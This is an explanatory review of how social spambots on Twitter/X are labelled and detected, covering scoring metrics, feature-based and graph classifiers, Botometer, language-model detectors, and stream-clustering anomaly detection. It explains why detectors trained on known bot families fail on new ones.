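# Detecting social spambots: the main techniques and why detectors trained on known bots miss new ones

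## What social spambots are and how detectors are scored

A spambot is an automated account on a social network that spreads unsolicited promotion, links or endorsements. A social spambot is built to pass as a person, with a filled-in profile, real followers and mostly harmless posts. Since 2010, researchers have published many detectors, which are rules, programs or services that label accounts as bot or human. Most of this work concerns Twitter (now X), because its data was unusually easy to collect for years. Many detectors label more than 95% of accounts correctly on the collections their developers use. But in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023), Hays, Schutzman and colleagues found that, for most pairs of public Twitter collections, a detector trained on one often did little better than a coin toss on the other. Understanding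 both results requires knowing what counts as a spambot, who decided which accounts were bots, and what the scores measure.

### Kinds of account

Researchers have no agreed definition of a social bot. Cresci (2020) observes in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* that computer scientists tend to focus on how automated an account is, while social scientists care more about its social or political effects. Many accounts also mix software with a human operator. Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, distinguishes what controls an account from what the account is for. A person can run a spam account by hand, and many bots are harmless, such as those that post generative art or add captions to videos. A spambot is an account that software runs to promote something, such as the Twitter "pronbots" that occasionally tweeted a link to a pornographic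 site.

Traditional spambots are early, simple bots that openly repeat links, mentions or adverts. In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) collected 100 of them. Anyone who opened one of these profiles could recognise it as a spambot, because the accounts did little except mention other users in tweets with a scam link, inviting them to claim a cash prize.

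The same researchers came across a very different group, social spambots, during the 2014 election for mayor of Rome. These automated accounts look ordinary when viewed one at a time. One of the runners-up had hired a marketing firm that used almost 1,000 of them. Each had a stolen photograph, an invented biography and location, and thousands of followers, most of them real people. The accounts posted a few tweets a day, mainly quotations, songs and YouTube videos, and dozens of real users replied to the quotations, apparently trying to start a conversation. But whenever the candidate tweeted, all the bots retweeted it within minutes.

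A fake follower exists to raise the follower count of whoever pays for it, and it may hardly post at all. In April 2013, Cresci and colleagues bought 3,351 of them from three online shops, including fastfollowerz.com.

A bot family is a group of accounts that share an operator, a purpose or a source. The Rome retweeters are one family and the prize scammers are another. Much of what follows depends on whether a detector's training data included accounts from the family being tested.

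### What operators gain

Some operators sell fake engagement. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought fake likes, comments, shares and views from ten sellers in autumn 2025 and traced them to 30,011 accounts on seven platforms. Ten euros was enough to buy 156,000 fake views on X. One seller, which they place in Russia, took in about $265,000 in cryptocurrency over two years. The accounts also promoted other content, most of it cryptocurrency scams and commercial advertising, with a growing share of politics.

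Some customers want reach, or to look popular. The Rome candidate's messages travelled beyond his own followers, and his engagement figures rose. Others want buyers. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (Rodič, 2025) cites work on bots that inserted mentions of low-value stocks into discussions of high-value ones.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how common such accounts are. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the European Union's code of conduct on disinformation, puts fake accounts at about 5% of Facebook's worldwide daily active people in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 4% in the third. Meta acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts in the fourth quarter. Both figures can be right because Meta catches many fakes within minutes of their creation, before they can become daily users. Neither figure is a count of spambots, because the definition of a fake account in Meta's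 *Community Standards Enforcement Report* does not depend on automation and also covers personal profiles made for businesses or pets.

### How researchers build labelled datasets

Platforms keep their removal systems secret, so outside researchers need their own labelled datasets, which are collections of accounts already marked as bot or human. Researchers get these labels in several ways, and each method yields a different sort of account.

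A honeypot is a dummy account that researchers set up as bait. Ordinary users have little reason to approach it, so accounts that do become suspects. Researchers also crawl the network and label accounts as spammers if they tweeted links on public blacklists of malicious sites. The yang-2013 dataset has 1,000 accounts labeled this way, plus 10,000 from the same crawl that had tweeted no such link and were treated as human. Researchers can also buy followers, which leaves little doubt about the label because the accounts sold are fake by definition, but this method yields only the kinds of fake accounts that sellers offer.

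Cresci and colleagues labelled their social spambots by comparing accounts within a group, whereas manual labelling usually means judging one profile at a time. They gathered everyone who had retweeted the Rome candidate, everyone who had promoted the hashtag of a mobile app called Talnts, and everyone who had tweeted suspicious Amazon links, then looked for shared behaviour within each group. They identified about half of the candidate's retweeters as bots, along with 94.5% of the Talnts accounts and 89% of the Amazon ones. This method finds bots that resemble one another, which suits detectors that look for resemblance. For the human accounts, the team sent a simple question to random Twitter users and kept the 3,474 who answered, after checking the replies by hand.

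Paid crowdworkers make larger collections affordable. In *TwiBot-20* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021), five annotators judged each account against a list of warning signs, such as identical repeated tweets and irrelevant links. The team trusted only annotators who got more than 80% of a set of known cases right. A label was settled if four of the five annotators agreed on it. Otherwise, the researchers messaged the account with a question. If that failed, they examined the account themselves and dropped it if they could not agree. Any account that Twitter had verified automatically counted as human.

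Four collections recur in the evidence on new bots:

- **caverlee-2011** has 22,223 spam accounts and 19,276 legitimate users, which its makers gathered with honeypots between December 2009 and August 2010.
- **cresci-2017** brings together the 3,474 humans who answered the question, 4,912 social spambots in three families, 2,661 traditional spambots and the 3,351 bought followers.
- **TwiBot-20** dates from July to September 2020 and spreads outward along follow links from politicians, companies, entertainers and athletes. It has 229,573 accounts, but most have no label; Hays and colleagues worked with 8,278 that do.
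- **Fox-2023** is the newest, and its bots are LLM-driven: a large language model writes their posts.

### The scores

Suppose a detector examines 100 bots and 100 humans. It flags 80 of the bots and 10 of the humans as bots.

Recall is the share of bots that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of humans it does not flag, 90 out of 100, or 0.90. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, 80 out of 90, or 0.89. Even when the detector stays the same, precision changes with the base rate, which is the share of bots among all the accounts examined.

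Accuracy is the share of all accounts labelled correctly, which in the example is 170 out of 200, or 0.85. It is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. On yang-2013, a program that labelled every account human would be right for 10,000 out of 11,000, an accuracy of 0.91, while catching no bots. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging recall and specificity. That program's balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing, while the example detector's is 0.85.

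F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.84

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a detector cannot make up for poor recall with excellent precision. But the 90 humans correctly left alone appear nowhere in the formula. The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four counts. Write TP for bots caught, FN for bots missed, FP for humans flagged and TN for humans left alone. Then

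MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

which here is (80 × 90 − 10 × 20) / √(90 × 100 × 100 × 110), or 0.70. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a detector that gets everything backwards scores −1.

The measures diverge when a detector makes mostly one kind of error, either missing bots or flagging humans. The table compares the example with a detector that flags too few accounts (20 bots and 2 humans) and a useless one that flags all 200.

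| Measure | 80 bots, 10 humans flagged | 20 bots, 2 humans flagged | Everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0 by convention |

The useless detector has twice the F1 of the timid one. The timid detector has slightly better precision than the good one, even though it labels four in five bots as human. A detector can fail in the same way when bots are well disguised, so high precision or specificity alone is poor evidence that it works.

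All of these figures require a yes-or-no verdict. Most detectors first produce a graded score, and someone then picks the threshold above which an account counts as a bot. The area under the curve, or AUC, doesn't depend on that choice. The curve plots recall against the share of humans wrongly flagged at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, with ties counted as half. The example has 100 × 100 = 10,000 bot-human pairs. A detector that answered only yes or no would rank 7,200 of them correctly (80 × 90) and tie on 2,600. Counting ties as half gives 8,500 out of 10,000, or 0.85, the same as its balanced accuracy. Graded scores break the ties and can move the area up or down. A good AUC shows that bots tend to rank above humans, but a threshold chosen on old accounts may still be wrong for new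 ones.

### Training, testing and the random split

A supervised classifier is a program that learns from a labelled dataset to separate bots from humans. It uses features, which are measured properties of an account, such as its age or its number of links per post. A flexible enough classifier can memorise the accounts it was trained on, so researchers hold some accounts back and score it on those. They often train on a random 80% and test on the other 20%. Feng and colleagues randomly split their labelled accounts 7:2:1 into training, validation and test sets. Developers use the validation set to compare versions and adjust settings before the final test.

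A detector can score well on a single random split of the data by chance. Cross-validation reduces the effect of chance by testing on several splits. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. The reported score is the average of the five results.

A random train/test split protects against memorising single accounts but not against learning the habits of one bot family. An 80/20 split of the 464 Amazon spambots in cresci-2017 puts about 371 in training and 93 in testing, and both groups share the same operator's habits. If those bots happen to share a creation month or a narrow range of follower counts, the classifier can learn that quirk and score well on the 93 without having learned anything about spam in general. A random split is also unlikely to keep a family together.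 The probability that all 100 prize scammers end up in training is 0.8 to the hundredth power, or roughly two in ten billion. Five-fold cross-validation repeats the same mixing five times.

A held-out test removes the overlap by excluding a whole bot family or dataset from training. Hays and colleagues trained on all but one of their collections and tested on the one left out. Separate collections can still overlap because they borrow from each other. For example, the 1,000 spammers of yang-2013 are also one of the traditional families in cresci-2017. A random split and a held-out test can therefore give very different scores for the same method, and only the held-out test measures performance on bots from a source the detector was not trained on.

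### Where to look for a bot

Researchers disagree about where to look for signs of automation. The oldest approach examines each account separately and assumes that a classifier with enough examples can recognize a bot by its profile, timing or language. Others define spam as a departure from normal use, so they don't need to know in advance what the next spambot will look like. Cresci and others look for patterns across groups of accounts, because an operator can disguise each account but still needs them all to promote the same candidate or product, which should leave a pattern. Critics such as Gallwitz and Kreil, whose work Hays and colleagues cite, checked individual accounts in popular datasets and reported that many of the supposed bots were people. If they are right, the accounts are mislabeled before any detector runs, and it is doubtful whether an outsider can tell a bot from a person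 at all.

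## Judging one account at a time: rules and trained classifiers

Spamming at scale tends to leave measurable traces. An operator with hundreds of accounts needs software to post from them, and has to put links or endorsements in front of strangers, most of whom will never follow back. The traces include how fast an account follows others, how often its posts contain a link, and which program sent them. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) argued that content, sentiment, timing and connections still help to distinguish bots from people, even though bots imitate humans in all four.

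If bots differ measurably from humans, a program can learn those differences from enough labelled examples, without a theory of what a bot looks like. It can then judge a single account immediately, without waiting for other bots in its group to act, and its owners can retrain it when spammers change their methods. Trained filters are also fast. *Towards Online Spam Filtering in Social Networks*, by Gao, Chen and colleagues, describes a filter that classifies clusters of similar messages, which is harder than scoring them singly, yet it handled 1,580 Facebook messages a second on one eight-core server.

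### Rules

The simplest detectors are hand-written rules. One such rule checks links against a blacklist of known malicious addresses, such as Google Safe Browsing. The detector follows each link through any redirects and flags the account if the final page is on the list. This catches phishing and malware, but only after someone has reported the site. Spammers can also hide links from the software. Gao and colleagues found addresses broken up with spaces, along with instructions to remove the spaces.

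A blacklist can miss many spammers. In *Die Free or Live Hard?*, Yang, Harkreader and Gu ran their trained classifier, described below, on a fresh sample of Twitter accounts and found 37 spammers. Only 17 of them had posted a link that was on Google's blacklist.

Rate limits restrict how much an account can do. Twitter let any account follow 2,000 others, but after that, how many more it could follow depended on how many followers it had. This obstructed spammers who followed strangers en masse in the hope that some would follow back. But online shops sold followers for between half a cent and five cents each, and Chao Yang and colleagues estimated that getting past the limit cost about $50. A cap on posts per hour stops floods of posts, but an operator can stay under it by posting more slowly from more accounts.

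A duplicate-text rule flags accounts that keep posting the same message. Spammers can evade it with tools such as Spinbot, which reword one advert into hundreds of versions. Measuring how similar an account's posts are, instead of counting exact copies, catches some of the accounts this rule misses. The same team ran three earlier detectors on their data. The one that counted only exact duplicates found 51% of the spammers, while the better of the other two, which measured similarity, found 73%. The team thought the similarity measure was the main reason for the gap.

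A spammer can easily evade a rule with one threshold after guessing the threshold. A classifier that combines twenty measurements is useful because it is harder to look normal on all of them at once.

### From an account to a list of numbers

A classifier works on a feature vector, a fixed list of numbers describing an account. The numbers come from the profile (age, follower count, whether there is a picture), the text (share of posts with links, similarity between posts), the timing (posts per day, gaps between posts) and the connections (how many of the people it follows also follow it). Choosing and calculating these numbers is called feature engineering.

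Here are two invented accounts. Account A is a spambot that pads out its adverts with quotations, and account B belongs to a journalist who often links to articles.

| Feature | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Age in days | 60 | 1,500 |
| Accounts followed | 1,900 | 450 |
| Accounts followed per day of age | 31.7 | 0.3 |
| Share of posts with a link | 12% | 25% |

The third row is an engineered feature, the second row divided by the first. It is odd for a two-month-old account to follow 1,900 others, though neither its age nor that number is odd on its own.

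### Trees and forests

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about an account's features that ends by classifying the account as a bot or a human. To choose each question, the training program tries many features and thresholds and keeps the question that splits the accounts into the purest groups. A common measure of impurity is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of bots in a group. It ranges from 0 for a group of only bots or only humans to 0.5 for an even mix.

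Suppose the labelled dataset has 100 bots and 100 humans, and the program tries the question "Do more than 40% of posts contain a link?" The answer is yes for 70 bots and 10 humans, a group with an impurity of 2 × 0.875 × 0.125, or 0.22. The other 30 bots and 90 humans have an impurity of 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.375. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.31, down from 0.5 before the split. If no other question gives a lower average, the program puts this one at the top of the tree.

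Suppose the program then divides the remaining 120 accounts with the question "Has the account followed more than 10 others per day, on average, since it was created?" The answer is yes for 20 bots and 5 humans, so the tree labels such accounts as bots. The answer is no for 10 bots and 85 humans, so the tree labels those accounts as human.

Account A passes the first question because only 12% of its posts have links, but it averages 31.7 follows a day, so the tree classifies it as a bot. Account B also passes the first question, and the tree classifies it as human because it averages only 0.3 follows a day. Links alone could not have produced both verdicts. Lowering the first threshold to 20%, for example, would have flagged B, the journalist, and still missed A, the spambot. However, the operator of A could evade the second question by leaving the account idle until it was 200 days old.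 Its average would then fall to 9.5 follows a day, and the tree would classify it as human.

A tree with many questions can memorise its training accounts. A random forest reduces this problem by training hundreds of trees, each on a different random sample of the accounts, and limiting each question to a few randomly chosen features. The trees make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. The forest's score is the share of trees that classify the account as a bot. Boosted trees, such as those built by the program LightGBM, are similar, but each new tree corrects the errors of the ones before it.

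### BotOrNot and the meaning of its score

The best-known detector of this kind is BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University opened to the public in May 2014. As Davis, Varol and colleagues explain in *BotOrNot* (2016), a user enters a Twitter name, and the service downloads that account's recent tweets and the recent tweets that mention it. From these it calculates more than 1,000 features in six classes:

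- **Network:** the shape of the webs of retweets, mentions and shared hashtags around the account.
- **User:** language, location and the date when the account began.
- **Friends:** how followers, posts and so on vary among the account's contacts.
- **Temporal:** the tweet rate and the spread of gaps between tweets.
- **Content:** linguistic cues, especially the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.
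- **Sentiment:** measures of mood, including emoticons.

Davis and colleagues took their training data from caverlee-2011, the honeypot collection. They downloaded up to 200 tweets by each account and up to 100 that mentioned it, for a total of 5.6 million tweets covering about 15,000 bots and 16,000 humans. They trained seven random forests, one for each of six classes of features and one for all the features together. Ten-fold cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.95, but they warned that this probably overstated current performance because the training data was old.

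If 300 of 1,000 trees classify an account as a bot, its raw score is 0.3. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, report that users commonly misread such a score as a 30% chance that the account is a bot, or as meaning that software writes 30% of its posts. The team added two corrections in 2018.

The first was calibration, which fitted a curve to convert the share of trees into an estimated probability. The curve keeps accounts in the same order, so the AUC does not change. But the probability is right only for a population like the training data, where about half the accounts were bots.

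The second correction allows for the base rate. Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues call the result the Complete Automation Probability, and it comes from Bayes' rule. For an account with score S,

P(bot | S) = P(S | bot) × P(bot) / [P(S | bot) × P(bot) + P(S | human) × (1 − P(bot))]

Here P(S | bot) is how often bots get score S, P(S | human) is how often humans get it, and P(bot) is the base rate. The team set the base rate at 0.15, the top of an earlier estimate that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. Suppose a score is nine times as common among bots as among humans. If half of all accounts were bots, an account with that score would have a 90% chance of being a bot. With a base rate of 0.15, the chance is 0.15 × 9 / (0.15 × 9 + 0.85), or 61%. If every account with that score were removed, about two in five of the removed accounts would belong to humans, even if the detector were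 perfectly calibrated.

### Features that are costly to fake

BotOrNot's designers gathered as many features as they could. Chao Yang's team, who also made the yang-2013 dataset, instead looked for features that a spammer could not change cheaply. They defined the robustness of a feature F as

R(F) = C(F) − P(F)

where C(F) is what it costs a spammer to evade the feature and P(F) is the profit from the spamming that evasion makes possible. They rated 24 features this way and judged 14 to have low robustness, 6 medium and 4 high.

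The share of posts with links was rated low because software can post harmless filler for almost nothing. Follower counts were also rated low because followers are cheap to buy. Account age, which nobody can edit, received one of the four high ratings. Old accounts were for sale, but the team cite a bid of $1,550 for one with about 1,390 followers. An operator can spend less by registering accounts and waiting for them to age, as account A showed.

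The other three concern an account's place in the network. The local clustering coefficient measures whether an account's neighbours know each other:

LC(v) = 2e / [K(K − 1)]

Here K is the number of neighbours of account v and e is the number of links among them. If someone's 10 neighbours are friends and colleagues, there might be 18 links among them, for a coefficient of 0.4. If a spambot follows 10 random strangers, there might be only one link among them, for a coefficient of 0.02. Betweenness centrality measures how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others. It is high for spammers because following unrelated strangers creates shortcuts between those strangers.

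The last of the four divides the number of accounts someone follows by the median follower count of those accounts. A spambot that follows 2,000 accounts with a median of 100 followers scores 20. An ordinary user who follows 200 accounts with the same median scores 2, and a celebrity who follows 300 other celebrities scores close to 0. A spammer could raise the average by following a few stars, but to raise the median, about half of the 2,000 would have to be popular accounts, which are unlikely to follow back or click on spam links.

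Chao Yang and colleagues combined their 10 new features with 8 older ones and tested them by cross-validation on 500 spammers and 5,000 other accounts. With a random forest, adding the new features raised recall from 0.73 to 0.84 and cut the share of other accounts wrongly flagged from 1.2% to 0.6%. The best version reached a recall of about 0.85.

They also ran the classifier on 3,500 unlabelled accounts, a test closer to real use. It flagged 70. On inspection, 37 were spammers, 25 were promotional advertisers and 8 were harmless. Precision was therefore 89% if advertisers count as spam and 53% if they don't. Nobody checked the other 3,430 accounts, so recall is unknown.

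### Neural networks that process posts

Feature engineering depends on someone thinking of the right measurements, but a neural network can learn its own from the text. It represents each word as a vector and combines the vectors into a summary of the post. Older designs, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory network), process the words in order and update a running summary. Newer ones start from a language model such as RoBERTa, which has already been trained on a large body of general text to give posts with similar meanings similar vectors. Training on labelled accounts then finds which regions of this vector space hold mostly bots.

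On TwiBot-20, tweet text alone has been weaker evidence than a few profile fields. *BotRGCN* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021) compared several detectors on this dataset. A three-layer LSTM that used only tweets was 71% accurate, while a random forest that used a few profile fields was 82% accurate. *CSC* (Qian, Zhao and Niu, 2026) found a similar gap, with 71% for RoBERTa and 81% for LightGBM.

Detectors that combine the two kinds of evidence do better. BotBuster has separate components for posts, profile data and posting patterns, and merges their outputs. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three datasets, and on all three it beat a random forest that used only profile and behaviour data.

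### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network adds information from an account's neighbours to its feature vector. It treats accounts as points and follows as links between them. Feng and colleagues first turn each account's description, tweets, counts and yes-or-no profile settings into one vector, and then update that vector in layers. One update, known as message passing, is

xᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Θ_self xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + Σᵣ Σⱼ (1 / |Nᵣ(i)|) Θᵣ xⱼ⁽ˡ⁾

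The symbols mean the following:

- xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector of account i after l layers.
- r is a type of link, either "following" or "follower".
- Nᵣ(i) is the set of accounts joined to i by links of type r, and |Nᵣ(i)| is their number. The inner sum runs over every account j in this set.
- Θ_self and Θᵣ are tables of weights that the program learns from the labelled accounts.

The new vector for account i is a weighted sum of its old vector, the average vector of the accounts it follows, and the average vector of its followers. Suppose each vector is a single number that is higher for more suspicious accounts. Account i starts at 0.2, follows two accounts at 0.9 and 0.7, and has one follower at 0.8. With weights of 0.5 for itself, 0.3 for accounts followed and 0.2 for followers, its new value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.50, which is higher than before because the accounts it is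 connected to are suspicious. A second layer brings in the neighbours' neighbours, and two layers worked well for BotRGCN. An ordinary classifier then classifies each account individually. The method uses connections between accounts, but it still depends on labels and does not search for groups acting together.

Averaging over neighbours helps if bots mostly connect to bots. In *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that only 53% of the links in TwiBot-20 join two accounts with the same label, against 92% in another collection, MGTAB. They added a second network that ignores the neighbours, so that an account's own features do not get averaged away. The combined model was 87.7% accurate on TwiBot-20 and 85.6% accurate without the part that uses the graph, so most of the accuracy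 on this collection comes from the account's own features.

### Asking a language model

A large language model can classify an account without any training on bots. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Bot Say?*, wrote an account's profile data as text and put it in a prompt after 16 labelled examples. Other prompts contained the account's posts, with similar labelled posts as examples, or a list of its followers and the accounts it followed. The final classification was the majority answer across the prompts.

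Off-the-shelf models did poorly on most of these prompts. On TwiBot-20, ChatGPT was 77% accurate when given profile data but only 57% when given posts. After tuning on 1,000 labelled accounts, the combined ChatGPT detector reached 90%, outperforming other detectors whose training sets were about eight times as large.

La Gatta and colleagues tested four smaller models without tuning. The best, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, was 67% accurate on TwiBot-20. The smallest Llama model was 51% accurate with no examples and 46% accurate with four. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to how accurate a current model would be with the same prompts.

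### Scores on known bots

The table gives recent scores for each approach. The test accounts always came from the same collection as the training accounts or the examples in the prompt, so these are scores on known bots. The random forest, BotBuster and untuned language model scores are from La Gatta and colleagues, the tuned language model scores are from Feng and colleagues, and the rest are from Qian and colleagues. CSC, Qian and colleagues' own detector, combines graph, profile, text and behaviour scores. TwiBot-22 is a successor to TwiBot-20 with close to a million labelled accounts, according to *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026). The TwiBot-22 column shows F1 because humans far outnumber bots in that dataset.

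| Detector | caverlee-2011, accuracy | cresci-2017, accuracy | TwiBot-20, accuracy | TwiBot-22, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.75 | – |
| LightGBM | – | – | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa, posts only | – | – | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| BotBuster, posts and profile | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.82 | – |
| BotRGCN, graph | – | – | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| CSC, combined | – | – | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Language model, untuned | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.67 | – |
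| Language model, tuned | – | – | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The 0.79 in the last row is not comparable with the figures above it. The scores Feng and colleagues report for other detectors in the same test are consistent with each other only if half of the accounts were bots, which makes a high F1 much easier to get. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports of accuracy above 98% for language-model detectors, but on specific benchmarks and under controlled conditions.

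Among these collections, scores above 95% appear only on cresci-2017. The choice of collection affects scores more than the choice of method. *TwiBot-22* (2022) reports that SGBot, a random forest that uses basic profile data, has an F1 of 0.95 on cresci-2017, 0.85 on TwiBot-20 and 0.37 on TwiBot-22.

Part of that last drop occurs because F1 falls when bots make up a smaller share of the accounts. The example detector from the previous section, whose F1 was 0.84 on equal numbers of bots and humans, would score 0.68 if only 15% of the accounts were bots. *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (2026) attributes the lower scores to a harder benchmark. The AUC results support this, since AUC does not depend on the share of bots and Qian and colleagues measured 0.93 for BotRGCN on TwiBot-20 but 0.78 on TwiBot-22. The graph's advantage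 also disappears on TwiBot-22, where LightGBM has the same AUC of 0.78.

### The assumption behind the scores

All the trained detectors rely on the bots they are used against resembling those in the labelled dataset. Training selects whatever thresholds or weights make the fewest errors on the labelled accounts, even if those values reflect a quirk of one bot family.

The comparison in *BotRGCN* suggests that detectors can do poorly on collections they weren't trained on. Botometer, a ready-made service trained on other collections, was 56% accurate on TwiBot-20. About 56% of the labelled accounts in TwiBot-20 are bots, so calling every account a bot would have been about as accurate.

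Detectors that use hard-to-fake features rely on a weaker version of the assumption, that future spammers will still have to reach strangers who don't follow them back. The Rome candidate's bots didn't have to, because their audience already followed them. The Botometer team acknowledge that supervised methods do badly on coordinated bots of this kind, and write that such a tool is "only as good as the data used for its training". Their remedy is to keep adding new bots to that data.

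An untuned language model depends least on labelled bots, since its prompt contains at most a few examples. It was also the least accurate detector in the table on all three collections where La Gatta and colleagues tested it. So far, the detectors that depend most on labelled examples of known bots have been the best at detecting those bots.

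## Treating spam as a departure from normal use: Miller et al. (2014)

Trained detectors depend on labelled bots, but spammers keep changing their content to avoid detection, as Hu and colleagues (2014) note in *Online Social Spammer Detection*. To keep up, someone has to label new accounts. Koggalahewa, Xu and Foo (2022) point out in *An unsupervised method for social network spammer detection* that this is slow and that experts disagree on the labels.

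Ordinary users aren't trying to evade detection, so their habits should change more slowly than spammers' habits. A detector could therefore model ordinary use and flag accounts that fall outside the model as outliers, an approach called anomaly detection. *Twitter spammer detection using data stream clustering* (Miller, Dickinson and colleagues, 2014) applied this approach to Twitter, where earlier studies had treated spam detection as a classification problem.

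This kind of detector was attractive because it might catch spam nobody had labelled. The decision tree in the previous section checked only links and follows, so it would miss a spambot that posts no links, follows nobody and sends strangers 500 mentions a day containing a phone number. A model of how many mentions people normally send would place that account far outside the usual range, even if no labelled dataset contained a spambot like it.

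### From an account to a point

The system represents each account as a vector of 126 features. Each vector is a point in a 126-dimensional space, and accounts with similar values lie close together. Of the features, 31 describe the user and resemble those in earlier studies. The other 95 come from the text of tweets and were new.

These 95 features are one-grams, which here means single characters. ASCII, the basic character set of English-language computing, has 95 printable characters: 52 letters, 10 digits, 32 punctuation marks and symbols, and the space. Character counts are crude, but spam can change them. Links add slashes and colons, mentions add @ signs, and hashtags add # signs. A spammer who rewords an advert to avoid a list of banned words still has to include the link.

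Clustering groups points by the distance between them and cannot determine which features matter. The system's builders therefore have to put the features on comparable scales, or a follower count in the thousands will outweigh a proportion between 0 and 1. Even then, text features will usually dominate the distance because they make up three-quarters of the dimensions.

### Clustering accounts as they arrive

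Tweets arrive as a data stream, an ordered and potentially endless sequence of data points. According to *Introduction to stream* (Hahsler, Bolaños and Forrest, 2017), a program that handles a stream must store only a small summary of the data, process each point once and in order, keep pace with arrivals, and adapt if the source changes. Standard clustering methods don't meet these requirements because they read the whole dataset several times.

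Most stream clustering algorithms therefore work in two stages. As points arrive, the algorithm sorts them into many small groups called micro-clusters and stores only a few statistics about each, such as its centre, weight and spread. When someone wants a result, the algorithm groups the micro-clusters into a smaller number of final clusters.

Miller and colleagues modified two stream clustering algorithms, DenStream and StreamKM++. In both versions, the clusters represent normal users, and the system labels an account a spammer if it fits none of them.

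### DenStream

Cao, Ester, Qian and Zhou introduced DenStream in 2006. It gives recent points more influence than old ones. The weight of a micro-cluster at time t is

w(t) = Σⱼ 2^(−λ(t − Tⱼ))

Here Tⱼ is the time when account j arrived, and λ is a fading rate that the user chooses. If λ is 0.1 per hour, an account has a weight of 1 on arrival, 0.5 after ten hours and 0.25 after twenty. The centre of the micro-cluster is the weighted average of its accounts. Its radius r, a measure of the accounts' typical distance from the centre, is the square root of the weighted average of their squared distances.

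A group counts as a cluster if its radius is at most ε and its weight is at least βμ, where μ is the weight of a fully dense region and β is a fraction that lowers the required weight. A group that meets the radius limit but weighs less than βμ is an outlier micro-cluster.

When an account arrives, DenStream finds the nearest established micro-cluster and calculates the radius it would have with the account included. If that radius is within ε, the micro-cluster absorbs the account. If not, DenStream tries the nearest outlier micro-cluster in the same way, and if that also fails, the account starts a new outlier micro-cluster. DenStream periodically deletes micro-clusters that have faded too far. To produce the final clusters, it joins dense micro-clusters that lie close together, so the clusters can have any shape.

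Here is an invented example with two features, the number of posts in every ten that contain a link and the number that contain a mention. A micro-cluster of normal accounts has its centre at 2 links and 3 mentions, a weight of 20 and a radius of 1. The maximum radius is 1.2. If a new account lies at distance d from the centre, the new radius is

r_new = √[w r² / (w + 1) + w d² / (w + 1)²]

| New account | Links, mentions | d² | New radius | Result |
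|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 3, 4 | 2 | 1.02 | Absorbed |
| Open spambot | 9, 8 | 74 | 2.08 | Rejected |
| Spambot that pads its adverts with quotations | 1, 3 | 1 | 1.00 | Absorbed |

The ordinary user also shifts the centre slightly, to 2.05 links and 3.05 mentions. If no more accounts arrived, the micro-cluster's weight would halve every ten hours. After about twenty hours, it would fall below 5, the minimum weight for an established cluster.

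Because the radius is an average, a heavy micro-cluster can absorb an account far from its centre. If the micro-cluster weighed 1,000 instead of 20, adding the open spambot would raise the radius only to 1.04, and DenStream would absorb it. To prevent this, a spam detector must either fade accounts fast enough to keep its clusters light or limit how far each new account can be from the centre.

### From an outlier to a verdict

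Ordinary DenStream treats outliers as provisional because, as Hahsler and colleagues explain, a stream can change so that earlier outliers become part of a normal group. That flexibility is useful for sensor readings but risky for spam. Suppose six near-identical spambots arrive within an hour of each other in the example above. The oldest still has a weight of at least 0.93, so together they weigh at least 5.6, which is above the minimum of 5. Unmodified DenStream would promote them to an established micro-cluster and treat a seventh spambot of the same kind as normal.

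A designer can prevent this by making the first rejection final and keeping rejected accounts out of the normal clusters. But then the model cannot learn from real changes in ordinary use. If a popular new app added a link to every post, its users would look abnormal until someone corrected the model. The program needs other evidence to tell a new habit from a new spam campaign, because both first appear as a dense group of accounts outside the normal clusters.

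### StreamKM++

StreamKM++ summarises the stream with a small weighted sample. It collects accounts in batches of fixed size. When it has two full batches, it merges them and picks enough representatives to fill one, favouring accounts that lie far from those already picked. Each representative's weight is the number of accounts it stands for. StreamKM++ later merges these summaries in the same way, so it needs little memory even for a very long stream.

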